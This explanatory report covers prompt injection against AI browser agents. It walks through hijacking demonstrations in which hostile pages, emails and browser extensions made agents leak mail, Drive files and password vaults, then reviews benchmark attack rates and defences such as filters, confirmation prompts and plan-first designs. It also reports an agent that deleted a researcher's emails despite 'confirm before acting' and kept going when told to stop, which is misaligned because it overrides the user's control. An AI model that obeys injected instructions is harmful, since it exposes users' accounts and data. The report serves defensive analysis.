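Perplexity blocked its agent's access to local files, but Zenity got past the block twice. OpenAI acknowledged the report it received in January 2026, and Anthropic classified the reports it received in December and January as "informative", according to SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking*. Bug-report programmes usually give that label to findings they don't plan to treat as vulnerabilities. SecurityWeek described both problems as still unpatched in August, a few days before OpenAI closed Atlas.

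Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* adds that some of the five companies issued patches while others called the behaviour intended. Both responses have some merit. Users want these products to read a page and then act in another account, so a company can't remove that ability without defeating the product's purpose. But no user wants their whole Drive shared with a stranger, and that outcome is unacceptable even if the ability behind it is intended. Michael Bargury, co-founder of Zenity, which sells a way of managing the problem, told reporters that "this is not a bug we can patch away".

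### Attacks through browser extensions

An attacker can also reach an agent through another extension in the same browser. LayerX found that any extension could send instructions to Claude in Chrome, extract information through it and make it act for the attacker. Anthropic replied that it already knew of the flaw and would fix it in the next version. LayerX says the fix was partial and the flaw could still be exploited.

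In July 2026, Manifold Security showed that another browser extension could make Claude in Chrome read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. Claude in Chrome has nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks, but it didn't check whether a click was genuine, so the other extension could fake one. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that Manifold rated the flaw high severity, or critical if the user had let Claude act without asking, because Claude would then read the data silently.

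The problem extends beyond Anthropic. *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) covers September research on agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon, as well as Claude in Chrome.

These attacks need more preparation than posting a comment on Reddit, since the user must first install the attacker's extension. A malicious extension with broad permissions can do a lot of damage without any agent. LayerX's result is worrying because its extension had no special permissions and could have done little by itself, but it could use Claude's access to the user's accounts.

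### What a demonstration proves

A successful demonstration shows that an attack can work on a particular version of a product with particular settings, but not how often it works. A video of an attack that succeeded on the second attempt would look the same as one that succeeded on the five-hundredth. Brave, LayerX and Zenity describe their successes but don't report how many attempts failed. They also chose which products to attack and which results to publish.

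Still, one success refutes a claim that a product blocks such attacks, and an attacker who finds a working method can use it on many people before the company responds. Trail of Bits, a consultancy, also exploited several agentic browsers in January 2026, with results ranging from spreading false information to leaking data between sites. When several teams using different methods find similar weaknesses, the commercial interest of any one team is a poor explanation for the findings.

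### The 2025 benchmarks

To measure how often attacks succeed, researchers have to run many of them under fixed conditions and count both successes and failures. Three benchmarks from 2025 did this with models that are now obsolete.

*WASP*, by Evtimov and colleagues at Meta, tested agents on imitation versions of GitLab and Reddit, where the attacker could post like any other user but couldn't change the site. The agents started to follow the injected instructions in 16 to 86% of cases, depending on the agent, but achieved the attacker's goal in only 0 to 17%. Evtimov and colleagues called this "security by incompetence", since the agents often failed to complete the attacks they had started.

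*RedTeamCUA*, by Liao and colleagues, combined imitation websites with a virtual desktop, so that text on a web page could lead to harm on the user's computer. It has 864 test cases. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet did what the attacker wanted in 42.9% of them, and OpenAI's Operator did so in 7.6%. Agents attempted the attacker's task in up to 92.5% of cases, much more often than they completed it. Many of these tests started the agent on the page with the injection, so they measure how it responds to an attack but not how often it would have reached that page on its own.

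*OS-Harm*, by Kuntz and colleagues, has 150 tasks based on OSWorld that cover harmful user requests, prompt injection and mistakes by the model. The models tested were fairly vulnerable to the injections, even though these were fixed in advance.

As agents become more skilful, incompetence prevents fewer successful attacks, just as it prevents fewer accidents. Suppose an agent starts to follow half of all injections but can complete only a fifth of those it starts. The attack success rate is 10%. If it becomes able to complete four-fifths and its judgement stays the same, the rate rises to 40%. Agents became much more skilful after these studies, as their OSWorld scores show, so clumsiness can't explain the lower attack success rates in 2026. The lower rates probably reflect better resistance or easier tests.

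Some newer academic studies report high success rates. Wang and colleagues' attacks on Atlas and Hossen's attacks on undefended agents, both described in the previous section, succeeded in most or all runs, though mainly on imitation websites.

### Rates in Anthropic's own tests

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, it published results from browser tests with an adaptive attacker, which can revise its attack after a failure. The attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded against the model alone, the model with Anthropic's original safeguards, and the model with improved safeguards.

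| Model | Model alone | Earlier safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The earlier safeguards barely helped Opus 4.5, but the improved ones cut successful attacks by more than four-fifths. The improved safeguards also made the choice of model less important, and Sonnet 4.5 with them was much safer than Opus 4.5 without them.

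The 1.4% is the share of attacks that succeeded, so it doesn't show how many environments the attacker broke into. Each figure rests on roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attacks. If the attacker used all 100 attempts in every environment, there were about 22 to 32 environments, and about 30 to 45 attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 with the improved safeguards. Those successes could all have come from one environment, or every environment could have produced at least one, so the 1.4% doesn't show how likely a determined attacker is to break into a particular target.

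In later results, the success rate of single attack attempts in computer use, where the agent controls a desktop, fell even more sharply. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the rates below. "Extended thinking" means the model reasons at length before it acts.

| Model | With extended thinking | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 20.0% |
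| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 14.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.43% | 0.39% |

The rate fell by a factor of about 40 between Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and Mythos Preview, released that April. *Prompt Injection Robustness* lists one success in 148 (0.68%) for Mythos Preview in browser use without safeguards. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval extends to about 3.7%.

No attacks then succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder. By the rule for zero accidents given earlier, the true success rate on similar scenarios could still be as high as about 2.3%. The tested agents ran in Anthropic's own software, so a developer who builds a harness around the same model may not get the same protection. Anthropic says that, among its tests of agent safety, Opus 5 improved most over Opus 4.8 on prompt injection in coding, computer use and browser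 use.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, calls Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model so far on an outside injection benchmark. It also says that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5. Anthropic observed this when people tried to misuse the model, but an attacker could also put such a claim in a web page.

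The demonstrations against Claude in Chrome don't directly contradict these low rates. Zenity and LayerX had reported their attacks to Anthropic by the end of January 2026, before it released Opus 4.6 and later models. SecurityWeek reported that Zenity's attack was still unpatched in August, but that doesn't show how often a newer model would follow the attack's instructions. Measuring that would require repeating the original attacks many times on the current product.

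Anthropic has a commercial reason to publish low attack success rates, and it chooses the browser scenarios for its tests. It has added a live bug bounty to its injection tests, which brings in attacks that its staff didn't design.

### How other companies' models compare

The security company Gray Swan tests models from several developers against prompt injection. In one test, 4.7% of single attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded, and 63% of attackers succeeded when they had 100 attempts. Success rates against Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 were as high as 92%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. In a later comparison of 14 models, the success rate after 100 attempts was 4.8% against Mythos Preview and 75.6% against the most vulnerable Gemini model.

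These tests cover agents in general, so a model's rank may differ when it works through a screen. Anthropic published both comparisons in support of its own models, although Gray Swan ran the first. The Google and OpenAI models tested are no longer those companies' latest.

In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams aimed at people (Fortune, 2025). It said that Atlas's agent mode increased the number of ways to attack a user, and that it planned to keep finding new attacks with automated tools and respond to them quickly.

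### Why one model can have several rates

VentureBeat reports results for Opus 4.6 that range from 0 to 78.6%, all from the same system card.

| Setting | Attempts | Safeguards | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted coding environment | 200 | No | 0% |
| Graphical interface | 1 | No | 17.8% |
| Graphical interface | 200 | No | 78.6% |
| Graphical interface | 200 | Yes | 57.1% |

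The setting affected attack success rates the most. A model that resisted every attack in a coding environment was easy to attack when it used a screen. A company deploying a browser agent therefore can't rely on a success rate measured in a coding tool, even for the same model.

Success rates also depend on whether the attacker can adapt. A benchmark with fixed attacks tests every model the same way and lets other researchers repeat the test, but developers can train their models on those attacks or similar ones. Adaptive attackers are a harder test because they can look for attacks the model hasn't learned to recognise. If models mostly recognise familiar attacks, as Ye and colleagues suspect, fixed attacks will succeed less often than attacks by skilled people.

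Researchers also count success in different ways. In *WASP*, an agent that began to obey the attacker but got lost before finishing counted as a partial success for the attacker, but not a full one. Either measure might matter to a user, because an agent that stops after opening the attacker's page has done no harm yet, while one that copies half an inbox before crashing has done a lot.

Models can rank differently from one test of resistance to prompt injection to another, which a single percentage would hide. Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, scored between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on tests of computer use, so at least one older model did better. On Gray Swan's benchmark, it had the best result recorded up to then, according to Anthropic.

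### One attempt or a hundred

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 1%, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The table shows other combinations of *p* and number of attempts.

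| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% |

Real attempts are not independent, and the measured rates grow more slowly than the formula predicts.

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of further tries allowed | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 in total | 38% | 33.6% |
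| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 in total | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 in total | nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| Mythos Preview, 14-model comparison | 0.6% | 100 in total | 45% | 4.8% |

For Opus 4.6, the formula predicts that an attacker would reach 79% after only eight attempts. In the test, it took 200.

The main reason is probably that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose each attempt has a 12% chance of success in 5% of scenarios and no chance in the rest. The average success rate is then 0.6% per attempt. After 100 attempts on each scenario, the attacker has almost certainly broken into all the vulnerable ones, or about 5% of the total. These invented numbers are very close to those measured for Mythos Preview. The repeated OSWorld runs showed that agents' successes on ordinary tasks cluster in the same way.

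The average therefore overstates how much repeated attempts help an attacker in a safe scenario, and greatly understates the danger to anyone whose task is one of the vulnerable ones.

Attempts can also depend on each other. Each failure may show the attacker which approach the model rejects, so the next attempt can have a better chance. But a company that notices repeated attacks can block the attacker's account or page, which reduces the number of attempts. A laboratory test that allows 200 attempts does not account for this blocking.

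An attacker who doesn't care which users fall victim can try many people once instead of one person repeatedly. If 10,000 agents read the same hostile comment and each has a 1% chance of obeying it, the expected number of victims is 100. That average is the same whether or not the attempts are independent, but dependence changes how much the actual number varies. For example, the comment may work on almost nobody, or on a large share of one product's users.

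### Attacks outside the laboratory

People have planted instructions for AI models on real websites, though the well-documented cases mostly had modest aims. The security company Kaspersky searched the open web for such instructions in 2024 and described the results in *Indirect prompt injection in the real world*. It found job applicants trying to impress automated recruiters, sellers promoting their products, and people protesting against AI or making jokes, but no one using the technique for serious harm. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found that 17 research papers on a public website contained hidden text asking AI reviewers for favourable assessments.

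The Kaspersky search predates nearly all of the browser agents in this comparison, and neither case involved stealing data through a browser agent. But both cases show that people will plant such text when it takes little effort and they expect to gain from it. They can gain more from an agent that can pay for goods or read email than from a chatbot that ranks CVs.

None of the accounts by Brave, LayerX or Zenity identifies a user who lost money or data to a real attacker. Their demonstrations used real services such as Reddit, Gmail and Amazon, but the researchers planted the attacks themselves, so the demonstrations are evidence only of what could happen to a user.

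The lack of confirmed victims is only weak reassurance, because such a theft would be hard to recognise. The request reaches the website from the user's own logged-in browser, and the task may appear to the user to finish normally. In Zenity's attack on Comet, the agent appeared to complete the requested task while the attacker took over the password vault. A victim who later found a strange order or shared folder might blame a stolen password.

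A user's risk depends on how common hostile pages are as well as on the attack success rate. Suppose an agent reads 100 pages a day and obeys 1% of the attacks it meets. If one page in 10,000 contains an attack, the agent meets about 3.7 attacks a year, and the user has roughly a 3.6% chance of being harmed by at least one. If it's one page in a million, the chance is about 0.04%, even though the model is the same. The model's developer can't control how common these pages are, but attackers can, and they have more reason to plant them as more people give agents access to their accounts.

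## Which defences help, and what do they cost?

Training and filters make an agent less likely to obey an attacker, while permissions, isolation and fixed plans limit the damage if it does obey. Training and filters have little downside for users but don't guarantee protection. Two of the strictest designs stopped every attack in their developers' tests, but designs of this kind make the agent slower, more expensive or unable to do some tasks. Confirmation requests protect less than they seem to, because people approve most of them.

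### Training the model to ignore injected instructions

Developers collect attacks that work on a model, then train the next version to continue with the user's task when it encounters them. They have to find these attacks before criminals do. OpenAI built an automated attacker to help, described in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). It is a language model trained by reinforcement learning on which of its attacks succeed. It can try an attack in a simulator and revise it before use, based on a full record of the agent's actions and its reasoning, which outside attackers can't see.

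In one demonstration, the automated attacker put a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the model against such attacks and gave it to all Atlas users. OpenAI's post shows that the automated attacker can find attacks, but it doesn't give attack success rates from before and after the training, so readers can't tell how much safer Atlas became.

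Trajectory Labs measured resistance more directly in a test that Anthropic commissioned, running 72 injection scenarios ten times each, including some in a browser. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that with permission checks switched off, 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models and 19.03% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

A model that resists commands on a page can still be fooled by an impostor's email. In *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) tried ten difficult attacks on two Claude models with Anthropic's default safeguards. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten. Claude Sonnet 5 failed twice, both times because an email came from an address that looked like a colleague's, and the model sent a sales report to the impostor.

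### Filters on pages and actions

A filter is a separate check, usually by another model. It can examine a page for injected instructions, or a proposed action before the harness carries it out. David C warns against filters that look for known phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly. Checking the action avoids part of this problem, because a payment to a stranger is suspicious however the attacker worded the request.

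Anthropic's auto mode checks both the content Claude receives and the actions it tries to take. If incoming content looks like an injection, the system adds a warning to what Claude reads. If a classifier blocks an action as risky, Claude looks for a safer route or asks the user. Auto mode began in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most Claude apps for individuals and small teams.

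With auto mode on, none of the Trajectory Labs attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. This is weak evidence that the filter works, because almost none had succeeded without it. There is better evidence for OpenAI's equivalent, Auto-review, which cut the attack success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%, a reduction of about 70%. The test left out further safeguards in Anthropic's and OpenAI's browser extensions, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

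Filters also miss some attacks. When Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode with examples built to find its weaknesses, the classifier missed 12% of them, and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Earlier safeguards for screen use did much worse. VentureBeat reported that more than half of attacks on Opus 4.6 still succeeded when the attacker had 200 attempts.

Each check uses extra tokens, and a filter can block harmless work. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of auto mode sessions included a blocked action. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the filter is useful, but doesn't say how many of the blocks were correct.

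### Do people read confirmation requests?

A confirmation request pauses the agent before a consequential action, such as a payment. In principle, it catches accidents as well as attacks, because the user judges the action whatever caused it. But the harness has to enforce the pause. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent still began deleting messages from her inbox, and it continued when she told it to stop.

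Even an enforced pause helps only if the user reads the request. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of them. Testers rejected about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers had nothing of their own at stake, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing the requests. Its usage data support the same conclusion, though. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them. They evidently read plans more carefully, although some may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach.

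Yan's study is closer to everyday browser use. In it, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and purchases. The agent proposed 18 actions in plain language, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested.

| Who decides | Unrequested actions blocked | Requests per person | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user approves every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 s |
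| A model decides which actions need approval | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 s |
| The user sets standing rules in advance | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 s |

The model in the second row referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, and people still approved nearly half of them. Some of these approvals were probably harmless. Of the people who decided on every action themselves, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm the flight, but only 21% let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

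Standing rules did worst because most people used them to postpone decisions. They chose "ask me" for 81% of the rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

People may also overestimate how attentive they are. In a survey of software practitioners, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 70.1% reported paying close attention to permissions. In an experiment, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a programming agent and were often highly confident while missing its hidden mistakes.

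Approval requests are part of the reason user review fails. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agent incidents and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't make clear what the action would do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that a bare "Allow this action?" leaves users to guess what they are approving, and describes approving a whole plan as one way to reduce the number of requests.

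Asking the user to approve every action would also take too long. People in Yan's study took about eight seconds per decision. At that pace, approving each of the 190 actions that Claude Opus 4.8 averaged on an *OSWorld 2.0* workflow would take about 25 minutes. Products therefore require approval only for actions they classify as important, and they can classify actions wrongly.

### Giving the agent less to reach

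An agent that isn't signed in to the user's email can't leak it, even if it obeys every instruction an attacker gives it. Atlas had a logged-out mode for this purpose. OpenAI recommended this mode for any task that didn't need an account, and advised users to sign in only to the necessary sites for other tasks. But a signed-out agent can't manage an inbox or change a booking, and it can still leak anything the user types into the request.

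Atlas also had a "Watch Mode", which Fortune (2025) described as a way to keep users aware while the agent worked on sensitive sites. Unlike signing out, it depends on the user paying attention.

Site permissions limit which accounts an agent can use. In the August 2025 pilot of Claude for Chrome, users could restrict the agent to particular sites, and Anthropic blocked whole categories such as financial services. eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot* reports that these limits, together with confirmation requests, helped cut the attack success rate from 23.6% to 11.2%. The figures don't show how much each measure contributed. A permitted site can still carry hostile text from strangers.

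Separate accounts reduce what an attacker can take from a permitted site. A mailbox used only for travel bookings contains no tax documents, and a card with a low limit caps the loss from a bad purchase. A virtual machine protects the files on the user's computer, but if the user signs in to email inside it, the agent can still send messages. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such isolation as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring.

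David C recommends that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent that had just read a stranger's email would lose access to the user's private files and to any tool the stranger couldn't use. This would prevent most theft, but it would also stop the agent from doing many of the tasks people want it for.

### Limits built into the browser

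A browser can enforce some of these limits itself. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Google's design, which puts several checks around the Gemini model that plans the agent's actions.

After Gemini proposes an action, a second model called the User Alignment Critic checks whether the action serves the user's goal. The critic receives a description of the action but not the web page, so instructions on the page can't reach it directly. If it rejects the action, Gemini tries again, and after repeated failures it can return control to the user.

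Chrome also restricts which sites the agent may use for each task. The full design has one list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. For example, an agent buying ingredients for a recipe might read a cooking site and fill a basket at a supermarket, but it couldn't open the user's bank. A separate check, which doesn't read web content either, must approve any addition to the lists. The model doesn't receive embedded pages, such as advertisements, from sites that aren't listed. Because a web address can carry private data, Chrome lets the model open an address it has composed only if the address is already publicly known.

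Finally, Chrome asks the user before the agent visits a site on a list of sensitive sites, such as banks, or signs in with a saved password. The agent also "will try to pause" before purchases and messages. That wording is weaker because recognising a purchase takes judgement, unlike checking a list.

The first version was simpler than the full design and tracked only the sites where the agent could act. That may be why Gemini in Chrome could read an embedded page from another site, as Roesner and Kohlbrenner found about two months later.

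Even the full design leaves gaps. If a task needs both an email site and a travel site, the agent may legitimately move data between them, and the site lists don't separate data the user meant to share from other data. The critic may also approve a harmful action that looks like part of the task. Parker gives no attack success rates or completion rates. Zenity's August 2026 attack on Gemini in Chrome shows that the product's combined defences could fail, but not which layer failed.

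The design adds a model check for each action, and some tasks will stop unnecessarily. Parker expected to adjust the site limits once Google saw how they affected real tasks. Google Cloud later told business customers that Chrome's auto browse feature includes the same critic and site limits.

### Fixing the plan before reading the page

Plan-first designs go further and keep untrusted content away from the model that decides what to do. A planning model writes a program from the user's request alone. A second model reads the untrusted content and fills in values the program needs, such as a date or a price, but can't add actions. If the program looks up a date in an email and then searches for flights, a hostile email can supply a wrong date but can't make the agent forward the inbox.

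This works best with an API, because each command's effect is predictable. The effect of a click depends on what is on the screen, so a planner without access to the screen has to write a plan that covers every possible pop-up, login page and failed click.

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) found in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* that plans for agents with well-defined tools averaged 3.7 branches, or points where the program chooses between courses of action. Plans for OSWorld tasks averaged 39.7, and roughly half of each plan covered situations that didn't arise in a given run.

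The paper reports that the design keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance, but that figure allows five attempts at each task. Of the 109 tasks that an undefended Claude Sonnet 4.5 had apparently solved, the defended agent solved 62 at least once in five attempts but only 31 on the first. Misleading content could also steer the defended agent into the wrong branch of its own plan.

*Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of this loss by planning one action at a time. The system covers the untrusted parts of the screen with labelled boxes, and the planner writes a small program for each action. Suppose the user wants to copy a customer's review into a product's "Description" field. The program specifies the field, and the harness then inserts the review. The planner never reads the review, so an instruction in it to use the "Title" field has no effect.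 The system also uses the covered screen to find the field, so an advertisement can't misdirect the click.

Seip and colleagues extend the approach to desktop programs. Their system hides everything by default and reveals only what it can attribute to a trusted source. Before the agent acts on a hidden value, the system has to confirm it independently, for example by checking an email address against the user's contacts.

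In *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) return to planning the whole task, but mostly avoid using the screen. They prepared a set of commands for each website and gave the planner documentation of what each command did.

| Design | Tasks completed with the defence | Without it | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plan, Foerster and colleagues | 31 of 109 on the first try | 109 of 109, by selection | 1.9 times the tokens |
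| One plan per action, Choudhary and colleagues | 53.6% | 55.1% | 10% more tokens, about 3 times the time |
| Hidden by default, Seip and colleagues | 30.6 to 38.9% | 58.3% | 7.5 times the tokens, or 4.2 with caching |
| One plan using site commands, Chow and colleagues | 77.8% | 55.1% | 327 seconds per task instead of 60 |

The rows use different tasks and models, so only comparisons within a row are reliable. Seip and colleagues' result comes from only 36 OSWorld tasks. In a separate test, their system hid 62 to 77% of the trustworthy elements, which probably explains much of the loss.

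The defences tested by Seip and colleagues and by Chow and colleagues stopped every attack in their tests, whereas up to 46% and 25.5% of attacks, respectively, succeeded against undefended agents. Choudhary and colleagues tested their defence only on ordinary tasks, so their security claim rests on a mathematical argument that assumes people have correctly labelled every untrusted part of each site.

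Chow and colleagues' agent is the only one that completed more tasks than the undefended agent it was compared with, partly because of the site commands. An ordinary agent with access to the same commands completed 66.7% of tasks, but 16.2% of attacks on it succeeded. Someone has to prepare the commands by hand for each site. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026), which argues for this approach, acknowledges that many sites offer no suitable commands or only a partial set.

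Plan-first designs also can't do every task safely. "Find the email from my boss and do whatever it says" makes the email the source of the plan, which these designs forbid. They don't prevent every bad result either. A seller's text can still make a counterfeit look like the best match, and Seip and colleagues' agent could still reveal private information in a public post.

### Booking a trip with access to email

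Suppose a user asks an agent to find a conference's dates in the organiser's email, book a flight and a hotel, and send the itinerary to a colleague. The agent works in the user's own browser, which is signed in to the mailbox, an airline and a bank, and has a saved payment card.

| What could go wrong | Defence most likely to prevent it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's email makes the agent forward private messages | A fixed plan that sends one itinerary to one named colleague | The itinerary itself could contain false details |
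| An advertisement on the travel site sends the agent to the user's bank | Site limits, or a browser not signed in to the bank | Harm on the sites the task does need |
| The agent copies private emails into a form on the travel site | A session without the mailbox | The user has to supply the dates |
| An email from a lookalike address gives false dates | Checking the sender against the user's contacts | An attacker who controls the organiser's real account |
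| A hotel's listing makes a bad room look good | The user's own check before payment | The user may see only the same listing |
| The agent buys insurance the user didn't want | A confirmation request that lists every charge | The user may approve it anyway |

Training and filters reduce the risk in the first two rows but do little about the insurance, because the page may contain no attack for a model to recognise. Asking users to confirm actions helps only partly. In Yan's study, 35% of the people who approved every action accepted $12 of travel insurance they hadn't requested, and 32% accepted a $25 airport lounge pass.

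The easiest protection is to split the task. The user can look up the dates, give them to a signed-out agent that compares flights and hotels, then sign in to the airline and pay without the agent. The agent has no access to the mailbox, so it can't be attacked through emails or leak them. This takes the user a few minutes and loses much of the convenience of using an agent. It also fits OpenAI's advice to give specific instructions and avoid broad ones such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed".

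### Can prompt injection be solved, or only contained?

OpenAI expects to work on prompt injection for years and says it aims to make attacks increasingly difficult and costly. David C doubts that developers can ever eliminate prompt injection. He recommends fixed limits that don't depend on a model's judgement, and logs that could reveal an attacker's failed attempts. He also warns buyers about any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

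The argument for using agents despite the risk is that attacks are succeeding less often. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that no attack in its original browser evaluation succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, even without filters. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in Gray Swan's general test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5.

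These numbers are far below the 11.2% from the 2025 pilot, which Willison (2025) called "still a catastrophic failure rate", but they don't meet his demand for protection that works every time. Anthropic developed its browser evaluation for that pilot, so newer models may resist its attacks partly because they have learned from similar ones. In the Trajectory Labs test, no attack succeeded in any of the 72 scenarios, but up to about 4% of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable. This estimate uses the 72 scenarios rather than the 720 attempts because repeated attempts at one scenario tend to end the same way.

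Anthropic doesn't claim to have eliminated the risk. On its help pages for Claude in Chrome, it still refers to "inherent risks" and names prompt injection as the biggest. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much risk is acceptable, which depends on what the agent can reach. A 0.1% yearly chance of losing $500 costs 50 cents a year on average. The same chance of losing $1 million costs $1,000 a year, and a small company might not survive the loss.

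If people approve most dangerous actions, a supervised agent is only slightly safer than an unsupervised one with the same model and access. The evidence for supervision is stronger when people review a plan or a few clearly described purchases than when they approve a long series of commands.

### Should organisations block these browsers?

In December 2025, analysts at the advisory firm Gartner wrote that chief information security officers "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future", TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers* reports. They were worried about prompt injection and about browsers sending the contents of open tabs to an AI company's servers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists further risks, including mistaken purchases, stolen passwords and employees who have an agent complete their security training for them.

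Security Boulevard's *Gartner's AI Browser Ban* (2025) agrees that caution is needed but calls a blanket ban futile, because the technology is already in use throughout companies. Randolph Barr, head of security at Cequence Security, told TechNewsWorld that employees will try these browsers at home and bring the habit to work through personal devices. Gartner's definition is also a problem, because it covers any browser that has an AI sidebar and can act for the user. Thurrott's *Gartner* points out that this would include Edge, which comes with Windows.

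Gartner also suggested that companies could assess the AI service behind a browser before allowing it. Two of the practitioners TechNewsWorld interviewed considered this impractical because AI companies don't let customers inspect their models and can change their terms at any time. Others doubted that training employees would be enough. Lionel Litty of Menlo Security, which sells browser protection, recommended limiting the sites an AI browser can reach, controlling what data can leave and scanning its downloads.

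Gartner's advice predates the 2026 models and the closure of Atlas, so the attack rates behind it are out of date. The reasons for blocking still hold for an agent with access to payroll or customer records, where one successful attack could be very expensive. They are weaker for an agent that compares suppliers on public websites from a separate, signed-out browser. A company can block agents from sensitive records and still allow them to compare suppliers, whereas a ban on the browser would block both.
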